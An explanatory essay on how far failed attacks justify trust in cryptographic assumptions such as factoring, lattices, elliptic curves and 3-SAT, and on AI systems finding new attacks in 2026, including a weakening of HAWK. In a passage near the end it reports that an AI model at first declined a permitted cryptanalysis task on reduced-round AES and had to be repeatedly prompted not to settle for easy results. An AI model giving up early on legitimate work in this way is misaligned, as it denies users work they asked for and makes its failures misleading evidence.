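The number field sieve went from theory to practice within a few years. John Pollard proposed it in 1988 for numbers of a special form, and in 1990 he and three colleagues used it to finish factoring 2^512 + 1, which has 155 digits. It was less clear whether a version for general numbers would ever be faster in practice than the quadratic sieve, an L(1/2) method.

Setting the o(1) terms in the two running times to zero gives a crossover point of about 413 bits, or 124 digits, where each method takes about 2^58 steps. This estimate was a good guide in practice. In 1994 a large team factored a 129-digit RSA number with the quadratic sieve. Two years later, another team factored a 130-digit one with the number field sieve and much less computation. Teams using the number field sieve went on to factor a 512-bit number in 1999 and an 829-bit number in 2020.

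Even here the formula overestimated the work. It gives about 2^79 steps for 829 bits, but the computation took about 2,700 core-years, or roughly 2^67 clock cycles.

Other algorithms have stayed theoretical. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which programmers use for large matrices, multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^2.81 steps instead of n^3. In 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the exponent to 2.376, and theorists have since lowered it a little further, but nobody uses these later methods in practice. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-bit numbers in O(n log n) steps, but their published algorithm uses the new method only for numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits.

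Sometimes the first algorithm remains impractical and a different one turns out to be practical. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, but it was slower in practice than the older simplex method. Narendra Karmarkar found another polynomial-time algorithm in 1984, based on a different idea, and software still uses algorithms derived from it.

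These cases are too few to estimate how often a galactic result becomes practical. But the number field sieve had an advantage over the matrix and multiplication algorithms because its crossover point was at a size people could already handle.

### How much a constant matters

When the news broke, Aaronson wrote that the constants in Anthropic's lattice algorithm make it impractical, but that people very often improve constants. How much such improvements help depends on how quickly an algorithm's advantage grows with input size.

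The table gives four crossover points, assuming the faster method's exponent is C times the value from its simplest formula. The 3-SAT column comes from Dias and Lima's table for OpenAI's general bound. The lattice column compares a quasi-polynomial attack with the fastest older method for finding shortest vectors, and keeps the rank fixed.

| C | Number field sieve beats quadratic sieve | n^(C·log₂ n) beats 2^(0.292n) | OpenAI's 3-SAT bound beats exhaustive search | Elliptic-curve bound beats Pollard's rho |
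|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 413 bits | n = 200 | 3 variables | 2^16 bits |
| 2 | 49,000 bits | n = 580 | 10^32 variables | 2^256 bits |
| 3 | 700,000 bits | n = 1,030 | 10^126 variables | 2^1,296 bits |
| 10 | 1.5 billion bits | n = 5,200 | 10^3,517 variables | 2^160,000 bits |

A constant of 10 would have made the number field sieve useless to codebreakers. A large constant does much less harm to a quasi-polynomial attack, because the attack's exponent grows so slowly. In the last two columns, the advantage over the older method grows only like a small power of log n or log b, so even with a constant of 2, the new method becomes faster only at sizes that nobody will use. The true constants are larger. Dias and Lima traced the constant in OpenAI's proof for random 3-SAT formulas, where a slightly better bound applies, and found it was about 600,000.

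Better constants alone won't make Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm usable either. Majdoddin, with Claude models doing much of the work, lowered the estimated point at which it starts to beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT formulas from about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). He estimates that no algorithm with the same grid structure can beat those methods below about 2^6000 variables, however good its constants are. The elliptic-curve attacks that rely on these counting methods would also need a new idea to become practical.

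### What a better lattice attack would need

CIRG expects someone to improve the lattice attack in the near future. It says a key question is whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards themselves. An improvement could make the attack much faster for very large n without speeding it up at n = 256.

For ML-KEM, the formula 2^(64p) gives a rough target. The three versions have ranks k of 2, 3 and 4, and their designers aimed to make them about as hard to break as AES with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, which is 64k bits in each case. If we count a quantum operation as equal to an ordinary one, the attack would take less work than the designers intended once p fell below k. For the smallest version, p would have to drop from at least 16 to below 2. To threaten the larger versions as well, p could grow no faster than k.

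A practical break would need a much smaller p, because quantum operations are slow. A quantum computer that performed a million operations a second would take more than 500,000 years to perform 2^64 of them, the number needed when p is 1. It could perform only about 2^45 in a year, so p would have to be about 0.7 for the attack to finish in that time. Attackers could use many machines at once only if the algorithm can be split between them.

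By comparison, Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in less than a week, using several billion (about 2^33) of its most resource-intensive operations. This is why CIRG still advises people to move to the new standards rather than keep relying on systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

According to a report that Tsai quotes, Anthropic said that its method could not be extended into a practical threat. That claim covers only its current method, and the history of linear programming suggests that a different method might lead to a practical attack.

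## Decades of failed attacks as evidence

Nobody can prove that factoring is hard, so people trust RSA mainly because nobody has published a fast way to factor. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Many able people have looked for a fast algorithm.
2. If there were one, they would probably have found it.
3. They haven't found one, so there probably isn't one.

Past failures say little about an algorithm that people would miss but a much better mathematician would find.

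### The calculation

Let p be the probability, before anyone has looked, that a problem is hard. Let d be the probability that the searchers would have found an attack if one existed. If the problem is hard, they are certain to fail. If it isn't, they fail with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is hard, given that they failed, is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

For p = 0.5 and d = 0.8, this is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Suppose a new searcher also has a 0.8 chance of finding any attack that exists, independently of the earlier searches. An attack exists with probability 0.17, so the new searcher succeeds with probability about 0.13. If the new searcher fails too, confidence rises to 0.96.

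Both the prior probability that the problem is hard (p) and the chance that the search would have found an existing attack (d) are guesses. Someone who starts at p = 0.1, perhaps because the problem has a lot of algebraic structure, reaches only 0.36 after the same failed search with d = 0.8. If nobody looked, d is zero and the absence of attacks leaves p unchanged.

### Searches that overlap

Suppose ten teams each have a 50% chance of finding an attack if one exists. If their searches are independent, the chance that all ten miss an existing attack is 1 in 1,024, so their failure raises p, the probability that no attack exists, from 0.5 to 0.999. If all ten use the same method, they succeed or fail together. Ten failures are then no more evidence than one, and p rises only to 0.67.

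Lattice research has overlapped in this way. The most practical attacks ignore the ring structure, as Ryan noted, so years of work on them hardly tested whether that structure is a weakness. The quantum attacks on ideal lattices from 2016 onwards were an exception. The number of papers can also be misleading. Bernstein (2026) thinks lattice attacks are advancing continually, but he dismissed one preprint this summer as basically standard enumeration after standard sieving.

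Overlap also matters for an AI searcher, because it learns from the same literature. If its chance of finding an attack that people have missed, if one exists, is 0.1 instead of 0.8, its overall probability of success is 0.017, and its failure raises confidence only from 0.83 to 0.85. A searcher with unfamiliar methods is more likely to find such an attack, so its failure raises confidence more.

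### How hard did people try?

Eight people found the small-characteristic algorithms of 2013. Two of them, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé, were also among the six who factored the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020. Many more people study cryptography, but most design schemes or prove reductions, and few spend years trying to factor faster.

Nobody knows how much those few have tried. A researcher who works on factoring for two years and gets nowhere usually has nothing to publish. The failures that become public are often announcements that turned out to be wrong. When Chen announced a quantum algorithm for lattices in 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) quoted a comment that earlier such algorithms had been incorrect or had worked only for simple special cases. Chen's algorithm failed within days. The proof that Simon's algorithm cannot be fixed was more useful than a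 retraction, because it spares others from trying.

Searching again with better tools can show how thorough an earlier search was. Anthropic did this in July with its Mythos Preview model. One target was a version of AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven, where the best attacks dated from 2013. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model improved on those attacks by a factor of 200 to 800, or eight to ten bits, almost entirely on its own. Few people had probably tried in the thirteen years between, since a modest gain against a weakened cipher threatens nobody, so the lack of progress was weak evidence that little was left to find.

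The other target was HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. Birch (2026) notes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found a hidden symmetry that roughly halved its effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key from about 2^64 to 2^38. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process. In the calculation above, this means that d for two years of review was lower than people thought.

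### Secret attacks

The argument also holds only if anyone who found an attack would publish it. Intelligence agencies don't publish the attacks they find, and the history of DES shows how far ahead of public research they can be.

IBM designed DES in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA, and neither would explain the choice of its S-boxes. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and follows how the difference passes through the rounds. Some differences come out more often than they would by chance, and these reveal bits of the key. The method easily broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987. DES held up surprisingly well. The attack on it needs about 2^47 chosen messages, and small changes to the S-boxes would have made it much easier.

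In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design of DES, explained that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, had chosen the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Public researchers therefore spent about sixteen years judging ciphers without one of the most powerful methods of attack. The British agency GCHQ had a similar lead in public-key cryptography. Clifford Cocks found what is essentially RSA there in 1973, four years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, but GCHQ didn't disclose it until 1997.

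Secret research can also provide evidence of security. AES has withstood a substantial amount of non-public testing by the NSA, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The NSA also approved elliptic curves for classified American documents from 2005, which it probably would not have done if it knew of a practical attack that a rival might also find. This evidence is indirect and covers only what the agency knew at the time.

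Attacks can now stay secret inside AI companies too. Birch noticed in October that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the hundreds of mathematical papers OpenAI had released. OpenAI might have tried to find attacks and failed, not tried, or found something and withheld it. OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithm in their December announcement, so their silence about a particular scheme is poor evidence that they failed to break it.

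### Factoring since 1977

Factoring has the longest and best-documented record. In 1977 Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, and the inventors of RSA offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, Rivest estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years with the technology of the day. In 1994 about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries decrypted it in eight months.

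The forecast was bad even for 1977, though people often tell this story as a warning about trusting hard problems. Rivest couldn't remember how he had arrived at the forecast. The researchers who checked it suspected he had assumed Pollard's rho method for factoring, on an imaginary machine that did a billion modular multiplications a second, and had written one zero too many.

Most of the gap came from the algorithm. The 1994 computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years, and one MIPS-year is roughly what a good minicomputer of 1977 could do in a year. With the quadratic sieve, one such minicomputer would have needed thousands of years rather than quadrillions.

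A much better forecast appeared within a year. The 1978 paper on RSA included a formula by Richard Schroeppel for the running time of a method that takes L(1/2) time. For the 129-digit number, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 steps. Sixteen years later, the volunteers used about 1.6 × 10^17 machine instructions. A step isn't quite an instruction, but the forecast was close.

Schroeppel's formula predated the number field sieve and so did not account for it. By the mid-1980s, several quite different algorithms took L(1/2) time with the same constant, and some mathematicians wondered whether this was the limit. These algorithms also overlapped, because they all depended on numbers about the size of √N happening to be smooth. The number field sieve uses much smaller numbers, which reduced the running time to L(1/3).

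The exponent has not improved since. In 1993 Coppersmith lowered the constant c from about 1.923 to 1.902, and in the 33 years after that nobody has published a better general factoring algorithm for ordinary computers. L(1/3) may be close to the best possible, but discrete logarithm algorithms for small-characteristic fields had also been stuck at L(1/3) for 29 years before 2013.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much evidence such a stall provides. After n failures in a row, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next m tries at m/(n + m + 1). If each year since 1993 counts as one failed try, the chance of a better exponent next year is 1/35, or 3 per cent. If AI did 33 years' worth of searching in one year, the chance would be 33/67, almost a half. Both figures are too high because the rule assumes that an improvement exists. I conclude from them only that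 a long stall is much weaker evidence against an improvement in a year with far more searching.

This September brought three new factoring records, the first since 2020. On September 3 an engineer named Eric Lu posted a factor of the 862-bit RSA-260 and joked that he had used pencil and paper. Thomé told Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that the job should take only about three times as much computation as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". An 895-bit number followed, and on September 19 Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit one with Claude, as he reports in *RSA-896* (2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

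These records came from faster engineering, with no new mathematics. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit key is still about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than the 896-bit number and would take a trillion GPU-years. Shorter keys have less margin. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents made 1,024-bit signatures easier to forge and also found an easier way to factor keys of that size.

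In late November a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic could factor in polynomial time on ordinary computers. Many people took six AI-generated papers from Google for its source. Charles Guillemet of Ledger, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, pointed out that the papers proved the running time of the existing number field sieve without unproved assumptions and gave no faster algorithm (BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026)). As of December 5 there was no public evidence of a break of RSA-2048, according to Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*

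### Beliefs that fell and beliefs that held

The table compares some long-standing working beliefs. Each is dated from the problem, conjecture or attack it goes back to.

| Belief | Since | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small-characteristic discrete logarithms take L(1/3) time | 1984 | Fell in 2013, with practical breaks |
| Elliptic-curve discrete logarithms over prime fields take exponential time | 1985 | Fell in 2026, with no published practical attack |
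| 3-SAT takes exponential time | 1999 | Fell in 2026, with a galactic algorithm |
| Structured lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | 2010 | Fell in 2026 for fixed rank, with a galactic algorithm |
| Attacking McEliece's disguise is much harder than decoding | 1978 | Fell in 2026, on current estimates |
| Factoring takes L(1/3) time | About 1990 | Holds |
| Decoding random codes takes exponential time | 1962 | Holds, with an exponent about a fifth smaller |
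| Finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^128 steps | 1998 | Holds to within about two bits |

The refuted beliefs had lasted between 16 and 48 years, and two of the three that still hold are no older than that, so age doesn't separate the two groups. Structure is a better guide, since small-characteristic fields, structured lattices and disguised Goppa codes all gave attackers special algebra to use. The beliefs about 3-SAT and elliptic curves were refuted because they were very precise. An algorithm only slightly faster than exponential was enough to refute them, and users lost nothing they could measure.

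3-SAT causes the most trouble for the usual argument that decades of failed attacks are evidence of hardness. Far more people work on satisfiability than on factoring, and companies use SAT solvers every day to check chip designs. This work produced excellent software and slowly lowered the base of the exponential running time, but it did not produce the method that refuted the hypothesis. Still, we can't estimate a failure rate from eight well-known cases, and a different choice of cases would change the proportions.

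### When an AI fails

Anthropic found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which shows that its search could find something new. This makes its failures to find better classical attacks on lattices, or better quantum attacks on unstructured ones, more informative. If the search had a 0.3 chance of finding an attack on unstructured lattices, assuming one exists, its failure would raise confidence that none exists from 0.83 to 0.88.

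The 0.3 is invented, but a company could measure it for an AI. It could give its model a hundred schemes with known flaws, leaving out any whose flaws appear in the training data, and count how many the model breaks, whereas nobody can rerun forty years of human research to see how often it would find a given attack. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has helped build CryptanalysisBench, a test of cryptanalysis for language models, with ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and the University of Haifa. Such a test can include only flaws that somebody has found, so it would probably overestimate a model's chance of finding the ones that everybody has missed.

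A failed attack is also weak evidence of security if the model stopped early. The Decoder reports that Mythos at first declined the AES task on the grounds that the existing attacks were unlikely to be improved. Willison quotes the researcher's later prompts, which repeatedly tell the model not to switch targets or settle for easy results. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, Anthropic could have recorded seven-round AES as having resisted attack.

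This is why CIRG wants AI companies to report how hard they tried as well as which systems they failed to break. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a failure followed a week of computing or a single prompt that the model refused. They would also need to know which model the company used, since a failure by last year's model is weak evidence about what this year's can do.

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence must not rest "on the absence of attacks". She wants it to rest on whether systems can withstand rigorous scrutiny and evolve in response to discoveries. The call for scrutiny agrees with the calculation, in which a lack of attacks is evidence only if somebody has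 looked for them. The ability to evolve is an engineering benefit that doesn't make a scheme more likely to be sound. A bank that can replace a broken scheme in a week is safer than one that needs ten years, but replacing the scheme doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

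## Which assumptions are trusted most and least

A security proof is worth little if its assumption amounts to saying that the scheme is secure. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor describes a designer who invents a signature scheme with very short keys and assumes that nobody who has seen many of its signatures can produce a new one. He asks whether this assumption is any weaker than what the designer wanted to prove.

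### Assumptions that can be tested

Naor sorts assumptions by how easily someone with an attack could demonstrate that the attack works. The designer publishes a challenge, and the attacker sends back a solution. The assumption might be, for example, that no algorithm running in time t solves random instances of size n with probability above ε.

| Grade | Time to set the challenge and check the answer | Example |
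|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Polynomial in n and log(1/ε) | Factoring |
| Falsifiable | Polynomial in n and 1/ε | RSA |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Possibly as long as the attack itself, because the checker may have to run it | Most ciphers and signature schemes |
| None of these | No known test | Knowledge of exponent |

For factoring, the obvious challenge is a random product of two primes. But if Eve can factor only one product in a million, she will almost always fail this challenge, even though her algorithm refutes the assumption for any ε below one in a million. Naor instead proposes publishing a hash function and a hash value shared by several million products. The function is easy to invert, so Eve can list the numbers with that hash value and try her algorithm on each. She wins by sending the two prime factors of any one of them, and anyone can check her answer by multiplying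 the primes and hashing the product. Naor knew of no similar method for RSA, where the challenge would have to include millions of separate public keys.

An attacker on a cipher may choose which messages to have encrypted based on earlier answers, so the checker can't rely on a fixed challenge and has to run the attacker's program and respond to its requests. Naor found no simpler assumption behind AES than the assumption that AES is secure. He said the most outstanding open problem raised by his grading was to find an equally fast cipher with a short challenge.

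### Assumptions with hints

In a q-type assumption, Eve gets q hints about a secret number x. She sees the points P, xP, x²P and so on up to x^q·P, and has to find x or compute something like (1/x)P. Her answer is easy to check. But each value of q gives a different assumption, and these assumptions become riskier as q grows. The scheme determines q, which in some signature schemes is the number of signatures Eve may see.

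In 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed how much the hints can help Eve. If the group has a prime number N of points and d divides N − 1, she needs only P, xP and x^d·P. On the earlier curve with 19 points, take d = 3 and x = 14. Since 14³ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 19, Eve sees P, 14P and 8P, but she doesn't know the multipliers 14 and 8.

1. Every nonzero number modulo 19 is a power of 2, so x = 2^k for some k from 0 to 17.
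2. It follows that x³ = 8^k. The powers of 8 repeat after six steps, so Eve compares x³P with P, 8P, 7P, 18P, 11P and 12P. It matches 8P, so k leaves remainder 1 on division by 6.
3. That leaves k = 1, 7 or 13, which give x = 2, 14 or 3. She compares 2P, 14P and 3P with xP and finds that x is 14.

She has searched lists of six and three candidates instead of one list of 18. For large N, she can search each list in about the square root of its length, so the attack takes about √(N/d) + √d steps instead of √N. If N has 256 bits and d is 2^28, that is about 2^114 steps instead of 2^128. Designers who know about the attack can compensate by using a slightly larger group.

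### Assumptions about what an attacker knows

In the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, Eve gets g and h = g^x for a secret x, and outputs a pair (g^z, h^z). For example, modulo 23 with g = 2 and x = 5, she gets 2 and 9, and choosing z = 3 gives the pair (8, 16). The assumption is that she can only produce such a pair by picking z first. This means that for any program that outputs such pairs, some equally fast program outputs the same pairs together with z.

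Someone who knows x can check the pair, since 8^5 also leaves remainder 16. But suppose Eve publishes a program that finds valid pairs in some strange way. To refute the assumption, she would have to show that no fast program could output z along with each pair. That is itself a hardness claim, and nobody knows how to test it.

Being falsifiable doesn't make an assumption more likely to be true. The hardness of discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields was easy to test and turned out to be false. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption may be true even though no experiment could refute it. But when an assumption can be tested, failed attempts to refute it count as evidence for it. Naor concedes that his grades ignore the history of attacks on an assumption, but points out that public challenges help create such a history, as the RSA and Certicom challenges did for factoring and elliptic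 curves.

### What falsifiable assumptions can't support

Some goals seem to require untestable assumptions. One example is a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), a single short message that convinces anyone that an NP statement is true. A cloud company could use one to show that it ran a long computation correctly. Because the message is far shorter than the usual proof, convincing messages for false statements exist, and a SNARG is secure if nobody can find them efficiently.

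*Separating succinct non-interactive arguments from all falsifiable assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2011) proved that no black-box reduction can base the security of a SNARG for all of NP on a falsifiable assumption, unless that assumption is false. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient challenger can play a game with the attacker and tell who won. The theorem assumes that some NP problems are very hard, and it applies to SNARGs that must stay secure even when a cheater chooses the false statement after seeing the system's public parameters.

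1. Imagine a cheater with unlimited computing power who produces false statements with convincing messages.
2. Because the messages are so short, she can choose them so that no efficient observer can tell her output from a true statement with an honest message.
3. Replace her with an efficient program that picks a true statement whose solution it knows and writes an honest message. Neither the reduction nor the challenger notices the change, because both are efficient.
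4. The reduction still wins the challenger's game, but now the whole attack is efficient. So the assumption was false.

The argument doesn't cover knowledge assumptions, because no efficient challenger can judge them. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) extends the barrier to cheaters who must choose the false statement in advance, for systems whose public parameters are much shorter than the solution being proved. Practical systems therefore use knowledge assumptions, or proofs that treat a hash function as a table of random answers. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldreich (2013) regards such idealised proofs as a "sanity check" from the standpoint of theory. Failing in the ideal model shows that a design is bad, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is secure.

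### Should assumptions be independent of schemes?

In a 2016 position paper, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai complained that cryptographers were inventing too many complicated assumptions that were hard to separate from the schemes they supported. They wanted assumptions that could be stated simply and without mentioning the scheme, for example, that a fixed problem is hard on random instances. Alice's assumption and knowledge assumptions would both fail this requirement.

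One objection is that assumptions can be simple and independent of any particular scheme and still be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was simple and independent, whereas the assumption that AES is secure concerns only AES and has held up. Requiring such independence would also have counted against RSA in 1977, because the RSA assumption is that nobody can invert the RSA function. People came to regard it as standard after years of failed attacks.

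Other objections are older than the position paper. Koblitz and Menezes argued in *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (2004) that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of real systems and often produces misleading papers. Goldreich wants every theorem to state its assumption, but he doesn't expect the theoretical order of assumptions to determine practical choices. Engineers also have to consider key sizes, the amount of computation required and legal liability. Independence is still a good test for detecting empty proofs like Alice's, but it doesn't settle practical questions such as which key a bank should buy.

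### Multilinear maps and obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation, the program-scrambling tool that can turn one-way functions into public-key encryption, is the best example of what worried Goldwasser and Kalai. Its first candidates relied on multilinear maps, which would let anyone multiply many hidden numbers together, whereas a pairing allows only one multiplication of two hidden numbers. With a multilinear map, ten people could agree on a key by sending one message each.

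Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed the first plausible multilinear map in 2012. Jean-Sébastien Coron, Tancrède Lepoint and Mehdi Tibouchi proposed another in 2013, and that summer Garg and five colleagues used multilinear maps to build the first candidate obfuscator for general programs.

Both maps hide each number under random noise. Users must be able to test whether a fully multiplied result hides zero. When it does, the hidden number contributes nothing, and the test returns an exact equation in the secret noise. An attacker who collects enough of these equations can use linear algebra to find the secrets.

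Cheon and four colleagues broke the map by Coron and colleagues this way in 2014. Its designers published a repaired version in 2015, and other researchers broke that within months. Yupu Hu and Huiwen Jia broke key agreement based on the first map the same year. These attacks didn't work on obfuscators, which didn't publish the hidden zeros the attacks needed, but in 2016 Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry found a way to attack several of them anyway.

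Huijia Lin and others then reduced how many hidden numbers an obfuscator has to multiply together, eventually to two, which an ordinary pairing can handle. The price was a set of new assumptions about extremely simple pseudorandom generators, and attackers broke some of those as well. Finally, Aayush Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction in 2021 that needs only four assumptions, all of which people had studied for other reasons:

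- learning with errors is hard
- a standard problem about pairings is hard
- noisy linear equations modulo a large prime are hard to solve when only a small fraction of them are wrong
- some pseudorandom generator is secure even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

This also made the security of obfuscation easier to test, because a challenger can efficiently judge an attack on any of the four assumptions. Judging an attack on an obfuscator directly would require the challenger to check that two programs agree on every input, which can take exponential time.

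Each problem must resist attackers who take 2^(n^ε) steps, for some ε above zero. The October algorithms invert the simple generators in 2^(o(n)) steps, which is far more than 2^(n^ε) for small ε, so they don't break the construction. The construction is much too slow to use, and a quantum computer would break its pairings.

### A ranking

The table ranks assumptions by how likely they seem to withstand new mathematical attacks that run on ordinary computers. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could easily change places. Large quantum computers would move factoring and elliptic curves to the bottom.

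| | Assumption | Algebraic structure | Age and attention | Trend of attacks | What would fall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-way functions and hashes | Very little | Since the 1970s, with many unrelated designs | Tiny gains against AES, some older hashes broken | For one design, only its users. For all of them, nearly all cryptography |
| 2 | Decoding random codes | Linear equations | Since 1962, in a small field | Exponent down by about a fifth | McEliece, probably HQC |
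| 3 | Unstructured LWE | Linear equations | Since 2005, with heavy study | Steady gains, slightly subexponential in some ranges | FrodoKEM, probably all lattice schemes |
| 4 | Factoring | Arithmetic of whole numbers | Since 1977, with few specialists | L(1/3) since about 1990 | RSA, probably finite-field Diffie-Hellman |
| 5 | Module lattices | Linear equations over a ring | Since about 2010, with heavy study | Galactic quantum attack in 2026 | ML-KEM, ML-DSA |
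| 6 | 256-bit elliptic curves | A group of points with coordinates | Since 1985 | Slightly subexponential in 2026, rumours of worse | ECDH, ECDSA, EdDSA, Bitcoin |
| 7 | Newer proposals | Varied, often a lot | Mostly since the late 1990s | Several practical breaks | Little in use |

Hash functions are trusted most because designers have so much freedom in building them, though particular ones have failed. A laptop can find two inputs with the same MD5 hash in seconds. Inverting MD5 is much harder, and the best published attack still takes about 2^123 steps, compared with 2^128 for brute force. Signatures can rely on hashes alone, and NIST has standardised such a scheme, SLH-DSA. Key exchange has no comparable option because nobody knows how to build it from a one-way function.

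The row for codes covers only random codes. McEliece's disguise would now rank much lower.

The last row includes schemes based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and on systems of quadratic equations. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke a version of Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's signature competition, in a weekend on a laptop. Months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an isogeny scheme that was still under consideration, in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's public keys reveal where a secret isogeny sends certain points. The attack depends on this extra information, and finding an isogeny between two curves without it is still an unsolved problem.

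### What changed in autumn 2026

A similar table from early 2026 would probably have ranked elliptic curves above factoring, since the best general attack on them took exponential time. Module lattices would have ranked just below unstructured lattices. Factoring has since moved up only because confidence in other assumptions has fallen. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

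But Anthropic also signed a joint statement with OpenAI, Google and five other companies urging everyone to move to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. The two positions are compatible, because a scheme can become less trustworthy and still be better than the one it replaces.

Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's similar advice. He would expect post-quantum schemes to be more vulnerable to AI attacks than older ones, because they are fairly new and much less studied. He decided that the likely explanation was a serious weakness in elliptic curves. He later reported hearing from a reliable source that the elliptic curve P-256 was "broken", though cryptographers may mean by this only that it is weaker than expected.

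His worry fits HAWK and SIKE better than it fits lattices in general. Ryan thinks the lattice standards still have solid foundations, and researchers have made many serious attempts to solve lattice problems, including the failed quantum algorithms of Chen and Simon. But they had tested the extra structure in the standards less thoroughly, and Anthropic found its attack there. People also worry about older systems. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported in October that OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results had alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers.

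People who can't decide which assumption to trust can combine schemes that rely on different ones. CIRG encourages such hybrids when the schemes have different mathematical foundations. The most widely used hybrid combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, and an attacker has to break both. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. But the failures may not be independent. Within about five weeks of the refutation of ETH, researchers had applied the refutation's counting methods to elliptic curves, factoring and some structured lattice problems.

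## Whether a superhuman mathematician could refute an assumption

The argument that a superhuman mathematician could break cryptography requires that, if a hardness assumption is false, the mathematician could find an algorithm that refutes it, and that this algorithm would work at real key sizes. If the assumption is true, there is no such algorithm to find, and as Saarinen (2026) writes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, AI "can't find bugs that aren't there".

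### Where extra ability would help

A superhuman mathematician could test far more ideas than people have time for, including unpromising ones. That might have been enough to break the discrete logarithm assumption in small-characteristic fields long before 2013, since the algebra was in textbooks and researchers had seen little reason to try it. It might also have uncovered the structure hidden in McEliece's public keys decades ago.

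Other attacks combined subjects that few people know equally well. Shamir broke the Merkle-Hellman knapsack with a method from integer programming, and the attack on anomalous curves uses p-adic numbers. The attack on SIKE used a theorem about curves of genus two that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The Bochum group applied a method for counting the solutions of logical formulas to elliptic curves within about two days of the method's publication. Saarinen thinks AI models have become good at cryptography partly because training on whole archives of research papers gave them extremely broad knowledge of the field.

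Sustained effort on one problem has usually brought gradual progress, as with decoding random codes, where researchers took 55 years to reduce the exponent by about a fifth. It can also turn an idea into a usable attack, as when mathematicians spent several years extending the number field sieve from numbers of a special form to numbers in general. Such effort matters most for the premise about real key sizes, because constants can decide whether that premise holds.

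### How an AI weakened HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme from 2022 that many people saw as a successor to FN-DSA. Its public key is a disguised description of a very simple lattice, the points with whole-number coordinates, and its private key removes the disguise.

Every lattice has some obvious symmetries, such as replacing each vector with its negative. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a less obvious symmetry of HAWK's lattice could attack HAWK, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found one. As Saarinen explains, the attack combines two well-known symmetries of the ring so that the hidden one appears as a shortest vector in a lattice anyone can compute. To recover a key, an attacker must then find shortest vectors in n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the degree of the ring. The designers had based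 their security estimates on attacks in a lattice of 2n dimensions.

For HAWK-256, the smallest version, Eve works in 129 dimensions. The usual estimate of 2^(0.292d) steps for d dimensions gives about 2^38 steps, which matches the figure in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For HAWK-512, the same formula gives about 2^75 if all other factors are ignored. The designers could have restored the old security level by doubling the key size. But that would have removed much of HAWK's advantage over other schemes, and they withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

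The researcher who ran the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management. Two copies of the model worked on the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other made it work.

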